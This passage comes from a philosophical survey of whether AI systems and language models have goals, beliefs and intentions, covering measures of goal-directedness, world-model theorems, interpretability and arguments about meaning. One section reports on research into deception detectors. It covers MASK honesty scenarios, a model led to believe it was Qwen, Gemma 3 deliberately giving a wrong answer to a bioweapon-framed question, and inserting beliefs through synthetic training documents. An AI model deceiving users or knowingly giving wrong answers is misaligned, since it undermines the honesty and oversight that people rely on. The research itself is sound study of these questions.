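| Controls an air conditioner by mistake, and so cools cold rooms | 0.69 |

The wires matter because, on this measure, a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect. A system that always does the worst thing is as unlikely to do so by chance as one that always does the best, which explains the odd-looking result in the last row. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could instead give negative scores to systems that do the worst thing.

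Bennett refused to ascribe beliefs to the thermostat because one simple rule covers everything it does. MEG cannot reflect this objection because it compares the goal's predictions only with chance, not with the rule's. The test for agents and devices does make the comparison with the rule, which is why the thermostat is a borderline case under that test. To meet Bennett's condition, a measure would have to quantify how much better the goal predicts behaviour than the best simple rule does.

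We also have to specify a system's options before we can calculate its score. If Dennett's lectern has only one option, staying where it is, it scores log 1, or 0. If we list moving as a second option that it never takes, and suppose it wants to stay, it scores log 2, or about 0.69.

### The case against an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that choices like this show nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property the system has independently of the model.

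In one argument about the details of MEG, they imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a strategy as any. They conclude that, according to MEG, an agent is goal-directed towards everything it cannot influence. But this mouse's MEG score is 0, as they acknowledge in a footnote. They add that 0 is also the highest possible score in that grid, so all behaviour there is equally goal-directed. This is true, but it is not a problem if we take MEG as a measure of evidence. Behaviour in this grid is no evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese, and to find out we would have to put it somewhere with cheese.

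Rajcic and Søgaard are right that judging a system by its performance can confuse wanting something with being able to get it. A hungry mouse with no sense of smell might do no better at finding cheese than one that doesn't care for it. They mention a proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues to estimate a system's abilities separately, and then ask how far the system uses them.

Their best argument is that any goal can be made more specific. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something to eat, or something to eat now. We can distinguish many of these goals by changing the grid, for instance by offering the mouse other food, but we will never distinguish them all. Realists faced the same difficulty with the frog that snaps at flies, so it is not unique to measurement. The argument is also compatible with a modest objectivity, because two observers who choose the same goal,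 options and policy will calculate the same MEG, just as two observers who choose the same reference point will agree about a car's speed.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that every attribution of agency is relative to a reference frame, which includes arbitrary commitments such as where the system ends and its environment begins. The comparison with speed is limited because there is no rule for converting one observer's verdict about agency into another's, as there is for converting speeds between frames.

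Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice that compete for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. This is a serious practical problem, because AI systems deal with people and with each other. But a quantity can have a definite value even when it is hard to calculate.

Rajcic and Søgaard object to identifying a system's goals from its internals instead of its behaviour. They argue that different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, and that part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they infer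 that networks do not encode goals directly.

The experiment supports much less than that. The classifier was given only the raw weights, not the networks' activity as they ran, and sorting points into two groups is hardly pursuing a goal. The point that systems can do the same thing by different internal means is stronger, but it counts mainly against using a single probe for all systems, and researchers can still study one system at a time.

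Rajcic and Søgaard argue that anyone who follows Dennett has given up objective measurement, because he allows several interpretations of a system to be equally good. This is a fair criticism of a pure instrumentalist, but a mild realist can reply that several patterns may really be present in the same behaviour, and that MEG measures how strong each one is.

### Keeping goals in balance

In one of Orseau and colleagues' trials, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. When agents had to keep a single goal throughout, this behaviour scored 92.1 as an agent and 64.5 as a device. Lower scores are better, so the test classified the triangle as a device. The researchers then allowed agents to change goals, with a probability that started high and fell over time, and the triangle's agent score improved to 30.3. A triangle that changed its goal every few steps would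 still look like a device or noise, however well it planned each step.

Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that instrumentalist accounts of agency always require a system's goals to fit together to some extent. Instrumentalists ascribe goals to explain a pattern in behaviour, and there is no such pattern without that fit. Realists instead ascribe goals on the basis of a system's inner states, each of which can have its content whether or not it fits with the rest.

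Suppose a delivery robot has one inner state that represents delivering a parcel and another that represents charging its battery. It plans perfectly for whichever state is active, but the active state changes every minute, so the robot goes back and forth between the street and its charger without ever delivering the parcel or fully charging. At each moment it seems to meet every condition of the standard theory. A simpler robot that charges whenever its battery falls below 20 per cent would get much more done.

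In *Representation and Agency*, Shea proposes that realists expand their account of agency to include mechanisms that keep a system's goals in balance, though he does not conclude that they are wrong about representation. He gives the example of someone who holds back at a buffet because their friends would think less of them for gorging. To act well, this person has to weigh food against reputation in a fairly stable way. Shea treats agency as having several dimensions, so a system can be more of an agent by planning better or by balancing its goals better. The balancing mechanisms matter more as planning improves, since a system that can pursue many complicated goals has more ways to undermine itself. He requires only some unity of purpose, because people are often incoherent too.

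This usefully corrects the standard theory, which considers actions one at a time. The delivery robot may do each thing on purpose and still be a poor agent over an afternoon.

### The world-model theorem

Even when behaviour shows clearly what a system is aiming at, it may not show what the system believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments. It has learned correctly that treatment A works for 40 per cent of its patients and treatment B for 60 per cent. Now it has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two different models of cause and effect fit everything that happened to the earlier patients:

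| Model the system may have learned | Treatment A with the drug | Treatment B with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| First model | Works for 20% | Works for 80% |
| Second model | Works for 80% | Works for 40% |

The system will choose B if it has learned the first model and A if it has learned the second, and we can't tell from its record which it has learned. Bellot and colleagues prove that in other cases the record is enough to rule out some choices.

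The medical system has only one goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what follows if a system can achieve many goals in the same environment. They assume that there are finitely many situations, that the agent can observe and reach all of them, and that the probabilities of each action's outcomes are fixed. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent can be imperfect, but its chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

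They prove that anyone who can see how such an agent responds to different goals can work out how its environment behaves. Suppose that a robot's push opens a certain door with a probability of 0.3. We set the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways, and it has to commit itself with its first move:

1. We offer "push the door ten times and have it open at most twice" or "push it ten times and have it open more than twice". The second has a 62 per cent chance, so a good agent chooses it.
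2. We raise the dividing line from two to three. Now "at most three times" has a 65 per cent chance, so a good agent chooses that.
3. The switch tells us that the door opens about three times in ten, although we have never seen anyone push it.

If P is the true probability and P̂ is our estimate, the theorem guarantees that:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If the true probability is 0.3 and the agent does at least 90 per cent as well as possible on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the estimate is within 0.07 of the truth. With 10,001 sub-goals, it is within 0.007. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the researchers still recovered a fairly accurate model.

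The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals concern only what happens next. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. A thermostat is close to this case because it reacts to the present temperature and does not plan.

### How far the theorem closes the gap

The theorem derives a model of the world, which the strong sense seems to require, from success, which is the weak sense's only criterion. It also improves on older results, which show only that any sufficiently consistent agent behaves as if it had beliefs and a utility function. Richens and colleagues show that a general agent's choices contain accurate information about its surroundings.

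But that information is in the policy, the complete list of what the agent would do for every goal and history. Somebody with a list of all the routes a taxi driver would take could draw a map of the city from it, but this would not show that the driver consults a map. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem does not show how an agent uses its model, or what it knows. The theorem would also apply to a giant lookup table with the right entries. A realist needs an inner state that represents the door and helps to cause the pushing, and the theorem does not show that the agent has one. It provides even less evidence of desire, because the experimenter gives the agent its goals.

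*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot observe everything. The extended theorem holds even for an agent whose sensors always show the same reading. This is less impressive than it sounds, because for the goals in the proof, such an agent can do as well as possible by deciding which outcome is more likely and then moving at random. It may also achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals are stated in terms of what the agent observes, the agent may not need to know the underlying world at all.

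Two other papers study the agent's memory rather than its policy. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) considers agents that have to bet on the outcomes of their actions. If two histories call for different bets, an agent that relies on its memory can bet well after both only if they have left its memory in different states. The paper proves that agents that do well on average must have internal states that distinguish many such histories. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents that are not told which task or environment they face, and so have to carry that information in memory.

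These results come closer to the strong sense because the states they require affect what the agent does. But they don't show what the states are about, or whether the agent can combine them in reasoning. A lookup table also has a state of this kind, its current place in the table.

Researchers can also look for the states directly. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, a written map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal one step at a time. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, with roughly 70 per cent accuracy. They then used the reconstructed map to check whether the model's wrong moves made sense given its own picture of the grid. On average, 58 per cent of them were the best moves available on that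 map. This helps address the worry about confusing goals with abilities, since a model with a poor map can pursue its goal and still go the wrong way.

The evidence is suggestive at best. Some wrong moves would match an inaccurate map by chance, and overall the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one did. Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's behaviour by altering its internal activity to represent the agent or the goal in a different place. Altering a single layer at the points where they had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, and then only at certain points in the text. The reconstructed map may therefore play little part in choosing the model's moves, even though researchers can read it in the model.

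## Language models and the agents built on them

Choosing moves on a grid is an unusual use of a language model, whose basic operation is to continue a text. The software divides the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. The network revises these lists through many layers, using earlier tokens to adjust the numbers for later ones, and then calculates a probability for every possible next token. After "The cat sat on the", for example, "mat" gets a much higher probability than "aardvark". The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

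The network's weights are the numbers that determine how it makes these calculations. Training sets them, and they normally stay the same while people use the model. The network's activations are temporary values it computes while processing a particular text. In the first phase of training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the network better at predicting the next token in a vast collection of text. In a later phase, people or other AI systems rate the network's responses, and further training makes highly rated responses more likely.

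### Which system would be the agent

Suppose a railway company uses a language model to run an assistant called Robin. The company's instructions describe Robin as a cheerful travel adviser, and the software can search the timetable, book tickets and keep notes. Asha tells Robin that the 9.15 to Leeds is not running today, and Robin suggests the 9.45. At the same moment, in another conversation, Robin advises Ben to take the 9.15.

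Whether Robin believes that the 9.15 is running depends on what we take Robin to be. There are three main candidates:

- **The trained network.** The same weights produce both replies, and Asha's news has not changed them.
- **The character in a conversation.** The text of Asha's conversation includes her news, which can affect every later reply to her. Ben's conversation does not include it.
- **The larger system.** This is the network together with its instructions, notes, timetable and booking tools. If the software copied Asha's news into notes that it consults in every conversation, Ben would get different advice.

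When a language model expresses conflicting beliefs in separate conversations, the network seems to contradict itself if it is the believer. There is no contradiction if each conversation has its own believer, because believers who have been told different things can disagree.

List holds that agency belongs to the whole system that a computer implements and not to the computer itself, just as we say that a person, not their brain, makes a choice. This rules out the company's servers as the agent but none of the three candidates. Goldstein and Levinstein think that questions about representation are primarily about the network, while questions about dispositions to act are about the chatbot that a company builds on it.

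The network and the conversation may both have beliefs. Chalmers (2025) distinguishes lasting attitudes from active ones in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, but judges that it is only when thinking about it. In a neural network, the weights would hold the lasting attitudes and the activations would hold the active ones. Robin's weights might then hold the belief that Leeds is in England, while the belief about the 9.15 exists only during Asha's conversation.

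### Names that nobody has used before

A system has intentional agency in the weak sense if ascribing beliefs and desires to it helps to predict what it does. To judge how much it helps, we need a rival explanation, and *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) develops one. The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a "cultural technology", like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because the page's author did, and the photocopier doesn't need beliefs for this.

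Language models also write sentences that nobody has written before, but the library view can explain this. A simple program that replaces one name with another could turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because the name gets its reference from earlier uses and the rest of the sentence keeps its structure. According to Lederman and Mahowald, a language model does something similar on a larger scale. It takes its words from its training text, and its output is intelligible because that text generally is, so a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

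New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although presumably nobody had used it for him before. In a harder version, the model draws a new picture with keyboard characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe the picture. Lederman and Mahowald assumed that models could do this but did not test it. Coding agents now routinely do something similar when they write a new function, invent a name for it and use the name correctly in other files.

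A defender of the library view can still look for people whose intentions give the new names their reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups:

- **The people who rate responses.** Models that have never had this phase of training also produce text that seems meaningful.
- **The model's makers.** A thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought of, because its makers meant its numbers to stand for temperatures. But if this explained the new names, the same network would refer to Robespierre if its makers wanted a chatbot, and to nobody if they wanted a tool for measuring how probable sentences are.
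- **The user.** Perhaps the user intends the name to refer to whoever fits the description. But if a random process had happened to produce the same request, the reply would still seem to be about Robespierre.
- **The reader.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option. Their worry is that a reader can also understand words that the wind has drawn in sand, and those words mean nothing.

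These answers rely on intuitions about odd cases, and a defender of the library view may not share those intuitions. But each attempt to save the view makes it more complicated. It is simpler to say that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, and this explanation also predicts how the model will answer further questions about Marion Starlight.

According to interpretationism, to have beliefs and intentions is to be a system whose behaviour is well explained by them, so the new names are direct evidence that the model has them. Lederman and Mahowald add that the names are some evidence for anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true. Suppose you give it a 30 per cent chance, and that the names would raise your confidence that models have beliefs from 50 to 80 per cent if it is true and make no difference if it is false. Your overall confidence should then rise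 by 0.3 × 30, or 9 percentage points. This calculation gives a convinced realist no reason to become more confident, but they might still count a successful explanation as some evidence of the inner states it relies on.

### Explaining what a language agent does

List thinks we have good reason to view many AI systems as intentional agents, because a description of their algorithms alone would miss much of what they can do. We can describe a computer as electricity flowing through microchips, as a series of logical operations or as a set of applications, and software engineers need the last of these descriptions. A description of a neural network in terms of beliefs and goals could be correct in the same way, even though the network only multiplies and adds numbers.

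List also points out that people want to know why an AI system did one thing rather than another, for example why a self-driving car drove through a junction instead of stopping. The most useful answer will often mention how the car represented its surroundings and what it was aiming at. He suggests that this gives engineers a reason to build systems with stable representations and goals. The reason is a good one, but it does not show that existing systems have such states.

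List's case is also hard to reconcile with his view of chess computers. He saw no need to treat them as agents that make choices, because a fixed rule determines each position from the last. A language model's weights also amount to a fixed rule, which maps each text to a set of probabilities. List could say that this rule is far too long to explain anything, but the same is true of chess programs that use large neural networks.

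The case for the intentional stance is stronger for language agents, which use a language model to plan and act. *AI Wellbeing* discusses agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans. Little connects these conversations apart from the goal of holding a party. They therefore seem to meet Bennett's unity condition, since no simple rule linking one kind of stimulus to one kind of response would cover them.

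Coding agents are a more recent example. They divide a large task into smaller ones, write code in several files, run tests and try something else when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein think it natural to say that such an agent has beliefs about the state of the code, wants to satisfy the user's request and intends to carry out its current plan. Many coding agents write out a plan and then follow it. The plan resembles what Bratman called an intention, since it settles what to do and the agent organises its later steps around it.

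Some critics object that a language model can only produce text. As Goldstein and Levinstein reply, we would not deny beliefs and desires to a person who could act only by writing, and engineers have also connected language models to robot arms. But they see three other difficulties with ascribing beliefs and desires to language agents:

- Users set the agents' goals.
- Many agents start each session without any memory of the last one.
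- An agent's behaviour reflects its original training, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request, and these may pull in different directions.

The point that an agent's goals come from its users is weak if a goal can come from somebody else and still be one's own, as with Ted's trained dog. Memory differs between designs, and Smallville's agents remembered previous days. Even an agent that forgets everything at the end of a session could have beliefs until then. The conflicting influences are a more serious problem, because an agent that follows whichever influence is strongest at the time may have no stable beliefs or desires to identify from the intentional stance.

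### Pretence and changes of belief

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, met this problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* while looking for ways to test deception detectors. Labelling a reply as deceptive requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. The researchers adopt the intentional stance and hold that a system has a belief to the extent that ascribing the belief predicts its behaviour, whatever its inner structure. The difficulties they found therefore apply to the weak sense.

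Smith and colleagues take one example from MASK, a set of tests for honesty. The instructions tell the model that it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House, and that nobody else knows about a recent incident there. The President then asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. This reply would count as dishonest under MASK, but Smith and colleagues suspect that the model was writing fiction.

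The researchers asked several models whether they would expect to see instructions like those in the MASK scenarios in real use. The larger, newer models mostly found the scenarios much less plausible than instructions from real users. When the researchers asked Gemini what job the writer of the instructions probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher. When they told Gemini it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always said it was Gemini. The researchers acknowledge that these questions may have prompted suspicions the model did not have before.

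When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept calling itself Qwen under ordinary questioning. It stopped only when they presented convincing evidence that it could not be Qwen or used something close to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's training. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed what the model believed about itself.

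We should expect a believer to be somewhat sensitive to prompts. Robin ought to change its advice when Asha says the train is not running. A model has little evidence about its own name besides its training and instructions, so a prompt can reasonably change what it believes about its name. The contrast between the Qwen and White House cases even counts slightly in favour of the intentional stance, since a plausible claim seems to change the model's beliefs, while an implausible one leads it to play along.

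A third example shows how one desire can be mistaken for another. A user asked Google's model Gemma 3 a multiple-choice question about viruses, demanded a single letter in reply and added that the correct answer would help to make a bioweapon. The model often gave a wrong letter, then announced that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plans. The wrong letter alone could look like an attempt to mislead the user, but a deceiver would be unlikely to announce the deception. It seems more likely that the model was trying to refuse while obeying the demand for a single letter.

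Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as perhaps the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs and desires. If a slight change of wording makes a model behave quite differently, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal. They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation produces a different agent, so an agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poetry discussed in another conversation. The second is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, underlies all the different outputs, and that the model does not always say what it believes.

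Treating each conversation as a separate agent works for Asha and Ben, but it does not help if the model's apparent beliefs change within one conversation for no good reason. Saying that the model wants to please the user has a different weakness, because almost any reply might be an attempt to please somebody. Unless we can say in advance what will please this user, ascribing that goal is no more predictive than saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is.

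It can also be hard to tell instability from learning. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that an early version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous offers if it had previously played the recipient. Perhaps it had learned something about the other player, or perhaps the earlier text had just made generous offers more likely. To decide between these explanations, we could reword the earlier exchange without changing what happened in it, and see whether the offers stayed the same.

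Smith and colleagues explain that such cases are difficult because we are unsure about both what a language model believes and what it desires. We can often work out a creature's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. We know roughly what animals want, for example, so we can infer their beliefs from what they do. In a conversation, there is also no clear line between what a model does and what it says, so we cannot catch it acting against its words. Robin is easier to interpret than a pure chatbot. If it tells Ben the 9.15 is running but books him on the 9.45, the booking is evidence about what it believes.

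Some people conclude that a language model's whole performance is role-play, and that mental terms apply to the model only as they apply to a character in a novel. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) raises two objections. One is that users find it hard to keep treating the character as fiction, because companies design chatbots to encourage users to sincerely attribute mental states to them. In a survey of more than 3,000 people in about seventy countries, about a third said they had at some point believed that their chatbot was sentient or conscious. But this is evidence about users, and a model does not acquire mental states because users forget that its character is fictional.

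The other objection is that role-play usually needs a player. An actor playing Hamlet has beliefs of his own, for instance about when to come on stage. A defender of the role-play view could reply that a book presents characters without playing them, but the network, unlike a book, has to produce new lines in response to what the user has just said. To produce lines that fit the character, it needs states that carry information about what the character knows and wants, even if it has no beliefs of its own.

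*Three frameworks for AI mentality* favors treating language models as minimal cognitive agents, whose states resemble beliefs and desires in several respects and to varying degrees. Chalmers proposes a similarly undemanding category, generalized propositional attitudes. A thermostat that represents the room as 60 degrees and aims at 70 would have attitudes of this kind, whether or not it has a mind. The category lets researchers discuss a model's goals without settling whether they are desires.

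### Representations inside the network

To decide whether a language model has beliefs and desires, a realist examines its internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein test language models against five conditions from rival theories of representation, and much of their evidence comes from a 2023 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues. Li's team trained a small language model on lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which players place black and white pieces on 64 squares, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained probes, separate classifiers that read a network's activations, to identify whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

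A successful probe shows that information about the board is present, but the network might not use it. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations to represent a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board, even when no legal game could have led to it. A realist needs this kind of evidence, because it identifies a state by what it represents and shows that changing the state changes behaviour.

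| Condition | Evidence that models meet it | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The states carry information about the world | Probes can read the Othello board from the activations | A network may not use all the information it carries |
| They affect behaviour | Changing the represented board changes the predicted moves | A change may affect one kind of question and not another |
| They take part in recognisable reasoning | A network that first memorised sums in clock arithmetic later learned a general method | Some evidence suggests that the Othello model relies partly on thousands of narrow rules |
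| Their structure mirrors what they represent | After examples of some colours or directions, GPT-3 could label others | Several different things can share one structure |
| They result from selection | Training keeps settings that improve prediction | The training rewards predicting words, not representing the world |

Goldstein and Levinstein answer the last difficulty by arguing that representing the world can be a good way to predict words. A model continuing a physics textbook will do better if it has some grasp of physics. They conclude that the case for representation is strong, but note that some conditions come in degrees and that a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet them.

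More recent work follows whole chains of states through a network. In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, turned particular inputs into outputs. To answer some questions, it combined facts stored separately. Many features were active for the same idea in English, French and Chinese. When the model wrote rhyming poetry, features for a possible rhyming word became active before it wrote the line that would end with that word.

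The model's representation of the rhyming word is the best candidate for an intention. It seems to stand for how the line is to end, and it helps determine the words that lead there. It does not record how things are, because the word is not yet in the text. A plan that lasts for one line of verse is much less than Bratman had in mind, but it is more than a reaction to the last word. Such results vary between models and tasks, however. When researchers altered a map they had reconstructed from a single layer of GPT-OSS-20B, the model's moves did not change.

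Trainers can also try to insert a belief. In a method Smith and colleagues describe, they generate many documents from a fictional world where some claim is true and train the model on them. Slocum and colleagues (2025) found that this sometimes fails to give the model the belief, especially if the claim is implausible. Perhaps claims are harder to insert when they fit badly with the model's other beliefs, as Davidson would expect of a believer. Or the new documents may be too few to outweigh the original training text. Trainers could tell these explanations apart by comparing plausible and implausible claims that are equally rare in that text.

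Goldstein and Levinstein hold that beliefs and desires require stable dispositions to act as well as internal representations, and the evidence leaves open whether language models have such dispositions. An internal state that guides behaviour after one prompt but not after a similar one may not have the causal role of a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier for realists to answer than for interpretationists, because researchers have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people but can inspect everything inside the models.

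### Beliefs and goals written in English

Some candidates for beliefs are easy to find in Smallville's agents because the software stores them as sentences. It records an agent's observations in a file called a memory stream and uses the language model to rate each memory's importance, select relevant memories, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the day. The agent's initial description, also in English, contains its goals.

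*AI Wellbeing* argues that these agents meet three conditions that Fodor set for having beliefs and desires:

1. The states can be true or false, or fulfilled or unfulfilled, as English sentences plainly can.
2. They have causal powers, since what is in the file affects what the agent does.
3. They obey the ordinary principles that connect beliefs and desires with action. An agent that wants to hold a party, and has a record of who lives in the town, goes and invites them.

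The paper concludes that such agents have a language of thought, and that it is English. The argument applies only to the whole agent, because the language model alone has no such file.

The argument makes the causal claim unusually easy to test. Suppose somebody changes the party's start time in the file from five to six. If the agent then tells its guests to come at six, the edited sentence passes List's test for a cause, because changing what the sentence represents changes the agent's behaviour to match.

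The agent's file is one of its own working parts, whereas a note on a fridge does nothing until a person with beliefs reads it. This is a reply to critics who might say that a sentence in a file is no more a belief than such a note is. English speakers give the file's sentences their English meanings, but the agent also uses them to find its way around Smallville, as the survival robot uses its own states. Searle would reply that nothing in the agent understands the sentences, and that adding a file to the network only adds more symbols.

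A better objection is that the file contains only a few of the beliefs the agent would need. It may contain the time of the party, but not that guests can't attend a party they have not heard about. If the agent believes this at all, the belief must be in the network's weights, where nobody can simply read it. The file may also conflict with what the network does. For example, it may contain a plan to visit the café when the network sends the agent to the library. To learn what the agent intended, we would then have to find out which states controlled its movements, and that requires looking inside the network as well as reading the file.

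### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers proposes a programme called propositional interpretability for finding such states. His long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of a system's most important propositional attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, an 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, the resulting goal of making that move, and the move itself.

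The programme adapts a problem that the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974. Lewis imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, and asked how we could work out what he believes, desires and means. Nobody knows a person this completely, but engineers come much closer with a neural network because they can record every weight and activation and rerun it under different conditions.

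A log of the concepts active in a system would not be enough to identify its beliefs and desires. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system might be representing that it should kill humans or that it should not. Identifying the complete proposition would still leave the system's attitude to it unknown. A system that represents that a bank often refuses loans to some group might believe this, suppose it for the sake of argument or have it as a goal.

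Chalmers finds that existing methods supply only parts of the log:

- **Causal tracing.** Meng and colleagues (2022) located activity that leads a model to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". By changing the model at that point, researchers can make it place the tower in Rome and advise visitors to fly there. But if the text begins "Rome has a tower called", the model does not continue with "the Eiffel Tower", as someone who believed the tower was in Rome probably would.
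- **Probes.** Feng and colleagues (2024) used separate probes to find names, countries and the links between them, and so could read off that Greg lives in Italy. Probes of this kind work for facts whose truth the researchers already know, and each new subject needs further training.
- **Sparse autoencoders.** These are networks that translate a model's activations into a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active at once. One version had 34 million features, with around 100 active at a time. Strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude talk about the bridge obsessively. The method finds concepts more readily than propositions.
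- **Chains of thought.** Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, often including goals. But what they write can leave out or misdescribe what actually led to the answer.

Researchers use probes and causal tracing to look for beliefs, but it is not clear how to extend these methods to desires. This is a serious gap because the standard theory of intentional action requires both. A newer method may help. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to take a network's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Researchers can therefore ask about a goal without training a new probe for it, though they still have to check that the answers are true.

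### The argument that models mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a language model's words do not literally mean anything:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if suitable intentions lie behind them.
2. Language models do not have suitable intentions.
3. So the words they produce have no literal meaning.

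They support the first premise with cases like this one. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. But most people would judge her statement false, which suggests that her intention settles what "bat" means here, even though her listeners had good reason to understand her differently. Similarly, whether it is true to call a tall five-year-old "quite tall" depends on whether the speaker is comparing him with other children or with everybody.

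Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the speaker's intention matters even when a word seems unambiguous, because sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves and the same marks could belong to endlessly many languages. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention helps to determine which language the sentence belongs to. Conventions alone do not determine the meaning, though they limit what a speaker can intend, since a speaker can't expect Canadians in Toronto to think of a car.

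To support the second premise, they argue that models trained only on text have no information about the things words refer to, and so cannot intend to refer to them. They also argue that the way models learn and process information does not give them the necessary attitudes. They accept that people can still gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, by reading what a model writes.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had earlier made a similar point about reference with a story about an octopus. It learns to imitate the messages that two people on separate islands send each other, but it has never seen the islands. When one of the people invents a catapult and describes it, the octopus supposedly has no idea what the description is about. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a clever enough octopus could form a hypothesis about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small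 to see. They also point out that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the model, so a causal chain connects the animals to the model's states. Many models now take in images as well as text, which weakens any argument that assumes they have only text.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree with Lederman and Mahowald that a new name can refer only if intentions lie behind it, but they reason in opposite directions. "Marion Starlight" appears to refer to Robespierre, and Lederman and Mahowald treat this as evidence that the model has intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye start from the claim that the model has no intentions, and conclude that its words refer to nobody. Because both sides accept the link between meaning and intention, resolving their disagreement requires independent evidence about whether models have intentions.

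Suppose a model writes, "A bat is stuck in the window." If the conversation has been about wildlife, the model's activations for "bat" probably already reflect that, because the network adjusts each word's activations based on the words before it. If researchers could change those activations so that the model went on to mention a missing wicketkeeper instead of an animal rescue centre, they would have found a state that plays part of the role Sita's intention plays.

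But if nothing in the conversation favours either meaning, the model might continue with either one, depending on which token the software picks next. There may then be no fact about which kind of bat the sentence was about when the model wrote it, whereas Sita had an animal in mind from the start. The argument for meaninglessness is therefore more convincing for an isolated sentence than for a coding agent, which has to use the name it invented consistently across many files.

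Other critics say that a language model is "just" predicting words. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, for example, called it "just a statistical algorithm". *Three frameworks for AI mentality* replies that one system can be described at several levels, and that explaining its mechanism does not make a psychological account redundant. The paper distinguishes deep psychological concepts, which depend on how a system works inside, from shallow ones, which mostly do not, and it counts belief and desire as shallow. An instrumentalist will agree, but a realist thinks that belief does depend on how a system works inside, so this reply will persuade only people who have already rejected the strong sense.

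Butlin's account offers one way to answer Wong's question of whether a system can act at all. Butlin denies that training a model only to predict the next word makes it an agent. But rewarding a model for completing a multi-step coding task could, since the model has to learn that reading the error message first makes the repair more likely to work. On this view, two language models might write equally good code while only one is an agent, because they learned to do it differently. Barandiaran and colleagues would deny agency to both, since neither depends on its own activity to keep existing.

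### What more evidence would settle

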